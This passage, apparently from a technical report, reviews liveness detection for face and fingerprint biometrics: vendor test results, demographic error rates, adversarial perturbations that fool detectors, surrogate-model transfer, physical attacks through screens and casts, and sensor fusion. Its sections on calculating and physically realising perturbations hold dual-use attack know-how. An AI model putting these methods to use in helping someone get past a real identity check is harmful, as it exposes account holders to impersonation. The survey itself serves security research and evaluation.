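| Idemia, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 s per transaction |
| Unnamed, active | 0% | About 6% | Not reported |

Out of 10,000 genuine customers, the Paravision system would reject fewer than 50 and the Idemia system about 480. Paravision (2026) claims that its system outperformed the best active system in both security and user experience. That is true only if systems that missed one of the department's limits are excluded, because the unnamed active system accepted no attacks but exceeded the 5% BPCER limit by one percentage point.

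The results also show that expensive attacks are not always the hardest to detect. Facephi, another vendor, describes class A attacks in the department's tests as prints and images on screens, class B as paper masks and replayed videos, and class C as sophisticated attacks that need special equipment and considerable investment. The passive system from the vendor Aware stopped every class C attack, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. But Paravision's was the only passive system within the APCER limit, so Aware's must have let through too many simpler attacks.

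### Unfamiliar people

Detectors can also depend on the people in their training data. The radar-and-sound detector UiAs, for example, was less accurate on new people. Results from the LivDet competitions also suggest this dependence: one casting material was very easy to detect in 2017 but of average difficulty in 2019, although both years used the same training materials. Micheletto and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the 2017 test including some people from the training set, and partly to a novice having made some of that test's casts.

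Detectors could also perform differently across groups of people for the same reason. The participants in CASIA-SURF are all Chinese, so a detector trained only on that dataset has no examples of darker or paler skin. It might mistake an unfamiliar skin tone for a printing flaw and reject the user. It might also miss a real flaw on a print of that person's face, which would leave them less protected from impostors. A fair test therefore has to include both BPCER and APCER for each group.

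Overall figures can hide such a difference. Suppose a detector rejects 20% of real users in a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and 1% of everyone else. Its overall BPCER is 2.9%, which would pass the 5% limit in RIVR.

Public measurements by skin tone, sex or age are much scarcer than measurements by attack or device. Facephi states that its algorithm showed no significant bias by demographic group in the Homeland Security evaluation. This is a vendor's description of its own product, and the word "significant" depends on the size of the test. If a detector rejects 2 of 200 people in one group and 6 of 200 in another, the rates are 1% and 3%. The standard error of the difference is

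$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{200} + \frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{200}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 percentage points. Statisticians usually call a difference significant if it is about twice its standard error. The two points between these groups fall short of that, even though people in one group are three times as likely to be rejected. With 1,000 people in each group and the same rates, the standard error would be 0.6 points, and the difference would be clearly significant.

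## How a calculated change to the input deceives a detector

A detector can fail on a new scanner or an unfamiliar mask even when nobody has targeted that weakness, but an attacker can also search for errors deliberately. The attacker takes an image that the detector correctly rejects, such as a photograph of a printed face, and uses a program to calculate a slight change to the pixels that makes the detector accept it. Researchers call this change an adversarial perturbation.

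A detector's error rate on ordinary images doesn't predict how well it will withstand such a search. In *Exposing Fine-Grained Adversarial Vulnerability of Face Anti-Spoofing Models* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a network classified 99.88% of ordinary images correctly, but a simple calculated change reversed its decision on 65.78% of images from the same dataset.

### The gradient and the limit on the change

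An attacker leaves the detector's weights unchanged and calculates how the liveness score would respond to a small change in each pixel. These responses form the gradient of the score with respect to the image. If the gradient at one pixel is +0.2, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.002. Where the gradient is negative, the attacker darkens the pixel to raise the score.

Let $x$ be the attack image, with pixel values from 0 to 1, $s$ the liveness score and $\tau$ the threshold. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

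$$s(x+\delta) \geq \tau \quad \text{and} \quad |\delta_i| \leq \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel } i$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to each pixel separately. If $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, no pixel may change by more than 8 levels on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, or about 3%, which is hard to see.

Without a limit on the change, the attacker could replace the whole image with a picture of a real person. A small $\varepsilon$ keeps the victim's face recognisable and lets researchers compare attacks of equal size. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* that hiding the change matters less in practice, because many access gates are unattended.

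### Why many small changes add up

Suppose a very simple detector computes a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, $z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker brightens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Every one of the 10,000 terms then rises by 0.0001:

$$\Delta z = \sum_i |w_i|\,\varepsilon = 10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1.0$$

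An image that started at $z = -0.5$ ends at $z = 0.5$, which raises its liveness score after the squeezing function from 0.38 to 0.62. The image now passes a threshold of 0.5, although no pixel has changed by more than 1% of the range.

Random noise of the same size would have little effect. About half of the terms would rise and half would fall, so they would mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of $0.0001 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, a hundredth of the shift caused by the calculated change.

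The effect grows with the number of pixels, even though larger networks tend to have smaller weights. In the next table, each weight is $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pixel values, which keeps the effect of random noise constant. The last row has as many values as a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Pixel values | Size of each weight | Shift from random noise | Shift from calculated change |
|---|---|---|---|
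| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 150,528 | 0.0026 | 0.01 | 3.9 |

### How far deep networks follow the simple example

Between the weighted sums of a deep network are simple steps, many of which pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. As long as a change to the image doesn't switch any of these steps on or off, such a network responds exactly like a weighted sum, with the gradient $g$ in place of the weights. For a small change,

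$$z(x+\delta) \approx z(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

and the largest increase within the limit comes from $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g_i)$, where sign is +1 or −1. This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues presented in 2015. A larger change switches some of the steps, and the gradient changes with them. Iterative methods therefore take several smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

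Tests on real detectors support the approximation only in part. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) compares two face detectors on OULU-NPU. One is CDCN, the network with central difference convolution. The other, SAFAS, is a standard convolutional network trained to work across datasets. The gradient attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 levels. The figures are APCERs:

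| Attack | CDCN | SAFAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 15.1% |
| Gradient, one step | 14.5% | 93.1% |
| Gradient, ten steps | 40.8% | 100.0% |
| Scores only, 1 query | 36.1% | 15.1% |
| Scores only, 1,000 queries | 62.3% | 22.9% |
| Calculated on the other detector | 72.4% | 16.5% |

A single step deceived SAFAS almost every time, as expected from the simple example. CDCN resisted that step, which the study attributes to central difference convolution. But this convolution subtracts neighbouring pixels, which cancels a perturbation only where it changes both pixels alike. An attacker can avoid the cancellation by brightening one pixel and darkening the next. The two detectors also had different training data (only CDCN's included OULU-NPU), so the comparison doesn't isolate the convolution's effect.

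The fourth and fifth rows describe an attacker who cannot see inside the detector. The attacker's program changes some pixels, asks the detector for a new score and keeps the changes that raise it. Under this attack the ranking reverses, and CDCN is much weaker than the other detector. One query did more damage to it than one step along the gradient. Either the query attack made larger changes, which is possible because the study gives a limit only for the gradient attack, or CDCN's gradient is a poor guide to its weaknesses. Either way, the 14.5% is poor evidence that CDCN is robust. A bank that tested both detectors with only one kind of attack could buy the wrong one.

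Yang and colleagues' results show that the approximation becomes inaccurate at larger $\varepsilon$. In the simple example, tripling $\varepsilon$ triples the shift. On their network, the one-step attack succeeded on 65.78% of images at $\varepsilon = 0.06$ and on only 69.83% at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, so most of the additional change did not help the attack. An iterative attack's success rate rose more over the same range, from 69.25% to 80.39%. Because the test images were a random sample of the dataset, some of the successes may be real faces that the network came to reject, which would not help an impostor.

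### Results on published face detectors

In *AdvFAS*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) attacked three detectors from other research groups, using the versions those groups had released. They had full knowledge of each model, and their five methods deceived the detectors in 71.8% to 100% of attempts on WMCA and on a dataset of masks. DBMnet was deceived in at least 99.65% of attempts on each dataset. HRFP, which had won a competition for detecting realistic masks, was deceived in 81.2% to 97.0% of attempts on WMCA and 71.8% to 88.4% on the masks. These attacks succeeded even though HRFP sends different parts of the face through separate networks, which might be expected to make an attack harder.

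The same study trained several detectors in the ordinary way and measured their accuracy before and after an iterative gradient attack:

| Detector, colour images from WMCA | Ordinary images classified correctly | Perturbed attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| DepthNet | 91.10% | 22.15% |
| ResNet-18 | 87.58% | 5.59% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.90% | 20.33% |

All three detectors missed most of the perturbed attacks, even though ResNet-50 has far more layers than ResNet-18 and DepthNet learns to predict a depth map. DepthNet did somewhat better on the mask dataset, where it detected 31.30% of perturbed attacks, compared with 99.59% accuracy on ordinary images. These detectors are now several years old, so the figures don't show how well current products perform.

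### Results on fingerprint detectors

In *Adversarial attacks on fingerprint liveness detection*, Fei, Xia and colleagues (2020) reported what they believed was the first such study of fingerprints. They attacked three detectors trained on data from the 2013 and 2015 LivDet competitions. Two were general image networks, AlexNet and VGG, adapted to fingerprints. The third used the Fingerprint Spoof Buster method, which examines patches around minutiae and was the most accurate detector they knew of.

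When the attacker had full access to the models, the one-step attack deceived them on roughly half of the images at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and on nearly all at 0.15, the largest limit tested. Iterative methods succeeded more often and needed much smaller changes on average.

Deeper networks were harder to deceive. Fei, Xia and colleagues suggest that a complex network learns a more complex boundary between real and fake. But Spoof Buster, unlike the other two, uses many patches instead of the whole print, so depth may not be the only reason. Attacks also succeeded less often on prints from scanners with higher resolution. This doesn't contradict the argument about the number of pixels, because the software resized whole prints to a fixed size before passing them to AlexNet or VGG.

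The perturbations were fragile. When the team rotated the perturbed prints, the detectors classified about half of them correctly again, and resizing and rotating together undid most of the attacks. In the simple example, a perturbation works because each pixel's change has the same sign as that pixel's weight. Rotating the image moves the changes onto other pixels, where their signs may match the weights' signs only by chance, and the total shift can fall from 1.0 towards the 0.01 produced by random noise. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so a brightened one and a darkened one partly cancel. The team made the perturbations slightly more durable by adding noise and small rotations while calculating them. Durability matters most to an attacker who wants to print an image or cast a finger, because the sensor will never record it at exactly the planned position and scale.

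### Are detectors easier to deceive than other networks?

A detector has only two possible answers, so any error on an attack image is the one an impostor wants. A face recognition network has thousands, and mistaking the attacker for a random stranger doesn't open the victim's account. But having only two answers doesn't make an error easier to cause. Fei, Xia and colleagues cite Goodfellow's results on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, where the one-step method caused errors on 99.9% of images despite ten possible answers, though with a generous limit of 0.25 on the change to the image. CDCN and SAFAS both have two answers, yet the same single step raised the APCER of one by 3 percentage points and of the other by 78.

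Detectors also depend on fine detail, such as printed dots and pixel grids, and a perturbation is fine detail too. Yang and colleagues tested this indirectly. Before calculating a perturbation, they added a learned pattern to each image to make the gradient more relevant to the difference between real and fake. When they shaped the pattern with local binary patterns, an older texture descriptor, the success rates of all five of their attack methods rose by 6 to 20 percentage points. Texture is evidently a good target for attacks. Finding out whether relying on texture makes detectors more fragile than other classifiers would require a comparison with a task that depends on coarser cues.

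The attacker's third advantage is that a photograph of the victim already satisfies the comparator, so the perturbation only has to deceive the detector. This holds only while the change is small. Cao and colleagues tested four attack methods, each in two versions, on 200 attack images and CDCN++, an extended version of CDCN. The methods used only the detector's decision, not its score, and were allowed to make clearly visible changes. They deceived the detector on 26% to 100% of the images, but deceived the whole system, which also checked image quality and identity, in only 1% to 47% of cases. Two of the methods start from an image of some real person and work back towards the attack image, which partly explains the lower success rate against the whole system.

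Smaller changes would probably preserve the match more often, because developers train recognition networks to ignore minor differences. But both Yang and colleagues and Fei, Xia and colleagues scored only the detector's decision, so their success rates don't measure how often impersonation would succeed.

### Attacking through a surrogate

A bank doesn't publish its detector's weights, and it can limit how many attempts a customer makes. An attacker can get around both obstacles by training their own detector for the same task, called a surrogate. They calculate the perturbation on the surrogate, then use it against the bank's detector. A perturbation that deceives both detectors is said to transfer.

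Transfer is possible because networks that learn the same task from similar data often come to depend on similar cues. In the example with 10,000 pixels, suppose the surrogate's weights have the same sign as the target's at a share $p$ of the pixels. The changes at those pixels raise the target's $z$ and the others lower it:

$$\Delta z = p \times 1.0 - (1-p) \times 1.0 = 2p - 1$$

With full agreement, the shift is 1.0. With 60% agreement, it is 0.2, which is twenty times the effect of random noise but only enough to move images across the threshold if they were already close to it. At 50%, the perturbation has no effect, and below that it moves the target's output further toward classifying the image as an attack.

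Measured transfer between detectors varies just as widely. Perturbations made against SAFAS, which deceived it every time, raised CDCN's APCER from 11.2% to 72.4%, more than any direct attack on CDCN in the same study. Perturbations made against CDCN raised SAFAS's APCER only from 15.1% to 16.5%. (The study's table appears to have its column headings swapped, a reading that its text and the accompanying BPCERs support.) The APCER of a third detector, MDFAS, rose from 4.2% to 13.3% with perturbations from CDCN and to 17.8% with those from SAFAS. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* suggests that perturbations from a strong surrogate work well on a weaker target, but this explanation is a guess because it rests on only three detectors.

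Yang and colleagues perturbed images to deceive one network and tested them on another, covering all twelve ordered pairs of four networks. Accuracy was above 94% on unchanged images and fell to between 23% and 81% on the perturbed ones. But the perturbation limit of 0.2 allowed each pixel to change by up to a fifth of its range, which is easily visible.

For fingerprints, Fei, Xia and colleagues found that transferred attacks were much less successful than direct ones. Deeper surrogates worked better than shallow ones, and combining several networks worked better than using one, probably because a perturbation that deceives several networks depends less on the quirks of any one. AlexNet was the easiest to deceive, and the minutiae-based detector was the hardest.

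### The adversarial test in LivDet2025

The 2025 fingerprint competition was the first in its series to include adversarial perturbations. In Challenge 3, Orrù and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows only that the target is probably a deep network. Their surrogate was VGG19, a network first trained on everyday photographs and then on fingerprints from LivDet 2015. They calculated perturbations with an iterative gradient method and gave the changed images to the three contact detectors, UNIFESP, jiiov and Derm C. They don't report the value of $\varepsilon$.

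The results cover 3,479 Green Bit scanner images of casts, divided into seven groups by material and method. Each cell shows the share before and after the perturbation. The last column shows how often Derm C could not process the image.

| Casts | Images | jiiov, accepted | UNIFESP, accepted | Derm C, accepted | Derm C, not processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensual 1 | 604 | 8.4%, 0.0% | 4.5%, 0.7% | 1.3%, 0.2% | 0.0%, 70.9% |
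| Consensual 2 | 376 | 18.6%, 32.7% | 28.2%, 6.1% | 1.1%, 0.0% | 6.6%, 88.0% |
| Consensual 3 | 564 | 0.0%, 0.0% | 2.5%, 1.6% | 3.5%, 0.0% | 2.7%, 80.5% |
| ScreenSpoof 1 | 441 | 58.7%, 71.9% | 29.7%, 3.4% | 51.7%, 0.0% | 19.0%, 33.1% |
| ScreenSpoof 2 | 476 | 49.2%, 78.6% | 16.8%, 1.5% | 31.3%, 0.0% | 18.9%, 33.6% |
| ScreenSpoof 3 | 493 | 30.6%, 78.1% | 26.8%, 1.2% | 23.9%, 0.0% | 17.4%, 35.3% |
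| ScreenSpoof 4 | 525 | 57.9%, 57.9% | 1.3%, 1.3% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 57.5%, 57.5% |

Only jiiov became easier to deceive. It accepted more casts in four of the seven groups, by 13 to 47 percentage points, and fewer in one. In each of those four, it had already accepted at least 18% of the unchanged casts. This fits the simple example, where a weakly transferred perturbation can deceive the detector only on images near the threshold.

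UNIFESP accepted fewer casts after the perturbation in six of the seven groups, and its overall APCER fell from 14.3% to 2.0%. The perturbation evidently made UNIFESP more likely to classify casts as attacks, since a detector it did not affect would have kept its old error rate. Orrù and colleagues instead call UNIFESP the most robust of the three detectors, and suggest that its fixed convolutional layers and traditional classifier respond to different changes than VGG19 does.

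Derm C almost entirely stopped accepting casts, while the share of images it could not process rose from 17% to 57%. The detector begins by locating minutiae, and the perturbation apparently disrupted this step. The organisers attribute the drop in APCER to these failures, which a system can treat as rejections, but the failures can't account for all of it. In the first ScreenSpoof group, Derm C had accepted 228 casts, and afterwards it accepted none and failed to process 146. Even if it had previously accepted all 146, it must have classified the other 82 as attacks. The disruption could also prevent an attacker's print from matching its owner, because many comparators need usable minutiae too, though Challenge 3 didn't test matching.

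The organisers say they attacked only images that the detectors had rejected, but then every "before" figure for acceptance should be zero. The last row is also odd, because its figures are identical before and after the attack for all three detectors, to two decimal places. Orrù and colleagues conclude that latex casts are hard to perturb, but the first consensual group was also latex, and the same treatment left Derm C unable to process 71% of those images. It seems more likely that the programs received the unchanged images twice. Without that row, jiiov's APCER rose from 25.9% to 40.6%.

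The organisers attribute the differences to architecture and suggest that transformers such as jiiov's respond to changes much as VGG19 does. But VGG19 is a convolutional network, like the feature extractors in UNIFESP, so one might have expected UNIFESP to respond more like it. The three entries also differ in training data, preprocessing and calibration, and three results aren't enough to tell which of these factors caused the differences. Random noise of the same size would have been a useful control. If jiiov had accepted as many casts with random noise, its errors would show sensitivity to poor images rather than transfer from the surrogate. Orrù and colleagues describe their attack as relatively naive and expect that an attacker who combined several surrogates could do considerably more damage.

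## How adversarial images become physical objects

A calculated perturbation is only a list of pixel changes. An attacker who can reach only the sensor has to print the altered image, show it on a screen or cast it as a fake finger, which makes it an adversarial presentation attack. Someone who could feed data straight to the detector wouldn't need such an attack because, as Zhang, Tondi and Barni (2019) point out in *Attacking CNN-based anti-spoofing face authentication in the physical domain*, they could submit an unaltered photograph of the victim.

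### What recapture does to a perturbation

Printers, screens and cameras all blur an image slightly, and blur removes fine patterns first. If a pattern repeats every $P$ pixels and the blur is Gaussian with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels, the share of the pattern's strength that survives is

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next keeps 0.7% of its strength. One that repeats every four pixels keeps 29%, and one that repeats every sixteen keeps 93%. A perturbation meant for a physical object therefore has to be coarser than a digital one. It also has to work when photographed from different angles, at different sizes and in different light.

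Attacks on detectors face a further difficulty that attacks on ordinary object classifiers don't, because displaying an image on a screen adds the traces that the detector looks for. Even if the attacker removes the traces of a screen from an image, displaying the result adds new ones, so the perturbation has to compensate for them in advance. Zhang and colleagues also explain that a clean photograph is a poor starting point because the detector already accepts it in digital form, which leaves no error to correct. They start from a photograph of a screen instead.

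Finally, the object still has to match the victim, so the attacker can't make the perturbation as strong as they like.

### Optimising over simulated distortions

The usual remedy is to simulate the distortions while calculating the perturbation. The program applies many random distortions $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ to the altered image $x+\delta$ and looks for the change $\delta$ that works best on average:

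$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} -\ln s\big(r_k(x+\delta)\big) + \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert$$

Here $s$ is the liveness score, and its negative logarithm is the cross-entropy loss for the answer "bona fide". The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large change. This method is called expectation over transformation. An invented example compares the scores of two perturbations:

| Perturbation | No distortion | Shifted | Blurred | Dimmed | Average loss |
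|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.45 |
| Coarse | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

An attacker using an ordinary digital attack would choose the fine perturbation because it scores better on the undistorted image. If the attacker instead averages the scores across the four conditions, the coarse perturbation comes out ahead, and it passes a threshold of 0.5 in all of them.

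### A face attack through a screen

Zhang and colleagues tried this on a complete face system with a colour camera, a recognition network and a detector. The detector was a general image network that they had retrained on about 30,000 photographs of faces on a screen and 13,000 frames of real faces. They knew everything about it, and they prepared the attack with the same model of phone that the system used. From 160 screen photographs of nine people, they calculated a stronger and a weaker set of perturbations, then displayed the altered images to the system:

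| Method | Digital, stronger set | Through the screen, stronger set | Through the screen, weaker set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 85.0% | 27.0% | 8.8% |
| Best ordinary iterative method | 100% | 42.2% | 28.5% |
| Simulated distortions | 100% | 82.5% | 75.0% |

The digital figures cover only the detector, while the other figures also require the system to recognise the victim. This extra requirement made little difference, since the detector caused 26 of the 28 failures behind the 82.5% figure and the recognition network caused two.

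The robust perturbations typically changed brightness by about 8% of its range in the stronger set and 6% in the weaker one, based on their average signal-to-noise ratios. Some of the digital attacks on face detectors were limited to 3%.

The detector rejected all 160 images when the team displayed them without a perturbation, so the perturbation accounts for nearly all of the attack's success. The detector is the weaker part of the experiment, because its real faces came from videos in an existing dataset, while the team photographed all the screen images with its own phone. The network may have learned differences between the cameras as well as differences between screens and faces. The study doesn't report how the detector classified a live person in front of that phone.

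### Learning the distortions with a generative network

A hand-written simulation contains only the distortions its designers thought of. *AdvGen* (Patnaik, Chansoriya and colleagues, 2023) uses networks to learn distortions from recordings. One network learns to turn a picture of a live face into a convincing print or replay of the same person. Another separates the traces of printing or display from the face. A generator then produces the perturbation. Training limits the physical and geometric noise the generator may add, keeps the face's recognition embedding close to the original, and uses a discriminator to make altered images resemble unaltered ones.

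The study lists success rates against ten published face detectors, including CDCN, the network with central difference convolution. All the images came from the OULU-NPU dataset:

| Attack | Lowest rate among ten detectors | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary iterative method | 34.5% | 46.4% |
| Simulated distortions | 47.7% | 58.4% |
| D2P, the best earlier method | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| AdvGen | 75.2% | 84.7% |

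AdvGen also changed the images less. On a similarity index where 1 means identical, its images scored 0.98 and those of the other methods between 0.32 and 0.64. In a separate comparison, the success of the ordinary methods fell from between 75% and 100% in digital form to between 23% and 41% in physical form, while AdvGen's fell from 100% to 81.02%. (The abstract gives 82.01%, which appears in neither table of results and may be the same number with two digits swapped.)

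These rates are hard to interpret because Patnaik and colleagues don't report how many ordinary prints and replays the detectors accepted, a control that would have been easy to include. The team used its own printer and screens, and detectors often accept ordinary attacks from unfamiliar equipment. The weakest adversarial attack succeeded in 23% of cases. Unless its perturbation made images look more like attacks, unaltered images probably passed no more often than that, which would mean AdvGen adds at least 58 percentage points.

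The success rate counts only the detector's decision, so it doesn't show how many images also matched the victim. It is also unclear how much the attacker knows about the detector, because the problem statement includes the detector's output but the final training loss has no term for it. The ten results are therefore weak evidence about detectors whose workings the attacker doesn't know.

### From ridges on a screen to ridges in a cast

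A fingerprint leaves less room for a perturbation than a face does. A cast reproduces the ridges and little else, so changes to the image background disappear. Changes to the ridges may survive, but they can move or erase the minutiae that the comparator uses.

*Realistic Fingerprint Presentation Attacks Based on an Adversarial Approach* (Casula, Orrù and colleagues, 2024) builds on a 2021 proof of concept by five of the same researchers. In the 2021 experiment, they made casts from perturbed images in the LivDet 2015 dataset and presented them to a detector they knew fully. About 28% of the casts passed in a single attempt, and about 100% passed at least once in ten attempts. Since a new cast might fool the detector merely by being better made, they also printed and cast the original images again without a perturbation. Those casts were not effective, which suggests that the perturbation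 caused the others to pass.

### What ten attempts are worth

Ten attempts make a modest success rate dangerous. If each one succeeds with a probability of 28%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-0.28)^{10} = 1 - 0.72^{10} \approx 96\%$$

With three attempts, it is 63%. But attempts with the same cast share that cast's flaws. In the next table, the success rate in a single attempt is always 28%, and only the differences between casts vary:

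| Casts | Success in one attempt | Success within ten |
|---|---|---|
| Every cast passes 28% of the time | 28% | 96% |
| Half pass 56% of the time, half never pass | 28% | 50% |
| 28% always pass, the others never do | 28% | 28% |

Differences between casts can only lower the ten-attempt figure below 96%. The 2021 result of about 100% is slightly higher, perhaps because it was rounded or because the attempts complemented each other. An attacker who changes the position or pressure after each failure covers more conditions than one who repeats the same movement.

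In the face study, the attack worked better on some people than others, which reduced the benefit of repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 82.5% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 99.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues instead calculated the chance for each of the nine people, assuming that the attacker picks three of that person's altered images at random. The average was 97.0%, because 21 of the 28 failures involved just two people. For one of those two, the chance was only 80.7%. With the weaker perturbations, the average was 95.8%, and the attack had difficulty with different people. Limiting attempts helps, but this attacker still has a very good chance with three.

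### Keeping the perturbation on the ridges

In their 2024 study, Casula and colleagues first examined why digital perturbations get lost in casting. They covered parts of each image in turn and recorded how this changed the score from their surrogate, the winning detector of LivDet 2015. Dirt in the background often pushed the score towards "attack". An ordinary perturbation can therefore fool the detector by altering the background, but this effect is lost in the cast. The team simplified the images so that the background carried no information, which forced the program to alter the ridges instead.

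The researchers began with 248 images of casts that the surrogate had correctly rejected, and made new casts only where the digital attack had succeeded. They recorded each new cast ten times, with small differences in angle, contact area and pressure. The scanner was a different model from the one that had recorded the original images, which made the test harder and more realistic.

The two controls were casts of the original images and casts of the simplified images without a perturbation. The surrogate scored the casts of the original images close to zero, apart from a few outliers. The casts of the unperturbed simplified images had more outliers, but few scored high. A good share of the perturbed casts passed the threshold of 0.5.

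The effect on the whole system was much smaller. In single attempts, the most effective version passed both the surrogate and the comparator 2.82% of the time. When the attacker could use seven kinds of cast in succession, one of them unperturbed, 64.40% of attacks passed the surrogate but only about 7% passed the whole system. Some unperturbed casts passed where perturbed ones had failed, so the perturbation doesn't account for all of the 64.40%.

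Casula and colleagues also report that, within ten attempts, more than half of the attacks passed the surrogate and more than 40% passed the whole system. The 40% is inconsistent with the single-attempt rate of 2.82%, because ten attempts that each succeed in at most 2.82% of cases can't succeed in more than 28.2% overall, whether or not they are independent. The percentages probably have different denominators. The single-attempt rate may include prints for which the team never made a perturbed cast, since they attribute one version's low rate to the small number of casts made. The 40% is therefore a poor basis for estimating the risk to a real system.

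### Detectors the attacker doesn't know

The more important test used eight systems from the 2019 and 2021 LivDet competitions. The attackers had designed the casts entirely on the surrogate, without knowing how these systems' detectors or comparators worked. Results varied widely. In the worst case, JLWLivDetD, the detector passed 93.09% of one version of the casts, and the whole system accepted 37.09%. If the system accepts only prints that its detector has passed, about 40% of the casts that passed the detector also matched their owner. The matching stage seriously hinders the attack, but an IAPAR of 37% is still far too high for a lock.

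The type of detector didn't predict how vulnerable it was. The 2019 detector with hand-designed features was vulnerable to every version of the attack, while a similar one from 2021 was the least vulnerable of its group. A stricter threshold wouldn't solve the problem either, because many adversarial casts scored as high as real fingers.

It is less certain that the perturbation caused these successes. Attacks normally work best on the model they were calculated for, yet JLWLivDetD accepted a larger share of one version than the surrogate did of all seven combined. The percentages may have different denominators, but the gap suggests that something besides transfer contributed. The most effective version also strengthened thin ridges so that they would survive casting, and the cleaner ridges may have made some detectors more likely to classify the casts as real fingers. Casula and colleagues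 compare the eight systems' results on the new casts with those on the competitions' original casts, which differ from the new ones in more than the perturbation. The fairer comparison is with unperturbed casts of the same prints, presented to the same system.

### The gain over an ordinary good fake

A perturbation is most useful to an attacker when the detector reliably stops ordinary fakes, as in the screen experiment, where adding one raised the success rate from zero to 82.5%. Many systems are easier to deceive. In LivDet2025, jiiov accepted nearly half of the ScreenSpoof casts without any perturbation, and in the UiAs study a realistic mask unlocked some phones in more than 80% of attempts. Against systems like these, making a better ordinary fake may be simpler, because a perturbation requires a surrogate model and can stop the fake from matching the enrolled user.

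The detectors in these experiments are also several years old. For the 2025 competition, Orrù and colleagues reused the surrogate method from the 2024 study, but they describe only digital changes to scanner images, not new casts. Their mixed results show how the perturbations transfer to newer detectors, but not whether they would have survived casting.

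## Whether more sensors stop a deliberate adversary

A detector that measures depth and heat as well as colour should be harder to fool, because an attacker has more to imitate. How much harder depends on whether one object can pass as real on every sensor, and on how the detector combines their data.

### One object in front of several sensors

An object has to look alive to every sensor at once, and these requirements often conflict. A rigid mask has the three-dimensional shape that a photograph lacks, but it blocks heat from the skin behind it. A thinner mask lets more heat through, but it also follows the attacker's face more closely, so its shape matches the victim's less well. A perturbation printed on the mask changes how it looks in the colour image but not its temperature.

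If a detector accepts a presentation only when every sensor stream passes its own threshold, adding a sensor can only reduce the attacker's options, provided the existing thresholds stay the same. An object that passes colour, depth and thermal tests would also pass the colour and depth tests alone. In practice, an operator may loosen the thresholds, because each added test also rejects some real users.

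Even with more sensors, an attacker may still be able to make a practical object that passes. A good mask can have both the victim's appearance and shape, so fooling the colour sensor hardly conflicts with fooling the depth sensor. Chen and colleagues tried realistic masks on commercial phones and tablets, and the masks succeeded in 64.17% of attempts on average without any calculated perturbation.

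### Why one stream can be enough

Many fused networks add up the evidence from their streams instead of testing each one separately, so a strong signal in one stream can outweigh the others. The earlier detector, for example, computes $z = 0.5c + 4d$, where the colour feature $c$ and the depth feature $d$ are +1 for a real face and −1 for an attack. An attacker who deceives only the colour stream gets $z = -3.5$ and a liveness score of 0.03. Deceiving only the depth stream gives $z = 3.5$ and a score of 0.97, so the attacker needs to deceive only the depth sensor.

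Giving the streams equal weight doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose two streams correctly give $z = -3$, and the attacker pushes the third to $z = 10$:

| Rule | Calculation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Average $z$, then convert to a score | $(-3 - 3 + 10)/3 = 1.33$ | 0.79 |
| Average the three scores | $(0.05 + 0.05 + 1.00)/3$ | 0.37 |
| Take the lowest score | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.5, only the first rule accepts the attack. The value of $z$ has no upper limit, whereas a score can't exceed 1. The minimum rule gives the strongest protection of the three rules, because an attacker who controls one stream can't raise the result above the lowest score from the others.

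### A limit on outvoting with summed embeddings

FMA-Net, the detector that adds up embeddings of length 1, lies between these cases. Let $b$ and $s$ be the unit-length embeddings of its descriptions for "bona fide" and "spoof", and let $u_j$ be the scaled embedding of stream $j$. Gao and colleagues choose the class with the higher total, so the decision depends on the sign of

$$D = \sum_j (b-s)\cdot u_j$$

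Each term is one stream's contribution, and a positive value favours "bona fide". The bound is derived here from this formula and is not a published result.

Because $u_j$ has length 1, its vote must lie between $-\lVert b-s\rVert$ and $+\lVert b-s\rVert$. An attacker who controls one stream can therefore change $D$ by at most $2\lVert b-s\rVert$, whatever they put into it. If two honest streams, meaning streams that the attacker doesn't influence, each vote $-m$, then

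$$D \leq \lVert b-s\rVert - 2m$$

The third stream can outvote the two honest streams only if $\lVert b-s\rVert > 2m$, so it cannot do so if each of their votes has at least half of the greatest possible strength.

If the two descriptions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, then $\lVert b-s\rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.9}$, or about 0.45, and each honest stream needs a vote of about −0.22. The clearest vote in the earlier invented example was only −0.11. A controlled stream could outvote two such votes, which total −0.22, at about half its maximum strength.

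A stricter threshold would change little. With a temperature of 0.01, as in that example, raising the required score from 0.5 to 0.99 raises the required $D$ only from 0 to 0.046. More streams help more. With $n$ streams, one of them under the attacker's control, each honest stream needs $1/(n-1)$ of the greatest possible strength:

| Streams | Strength that each honest stream needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
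| 3 | 50% |
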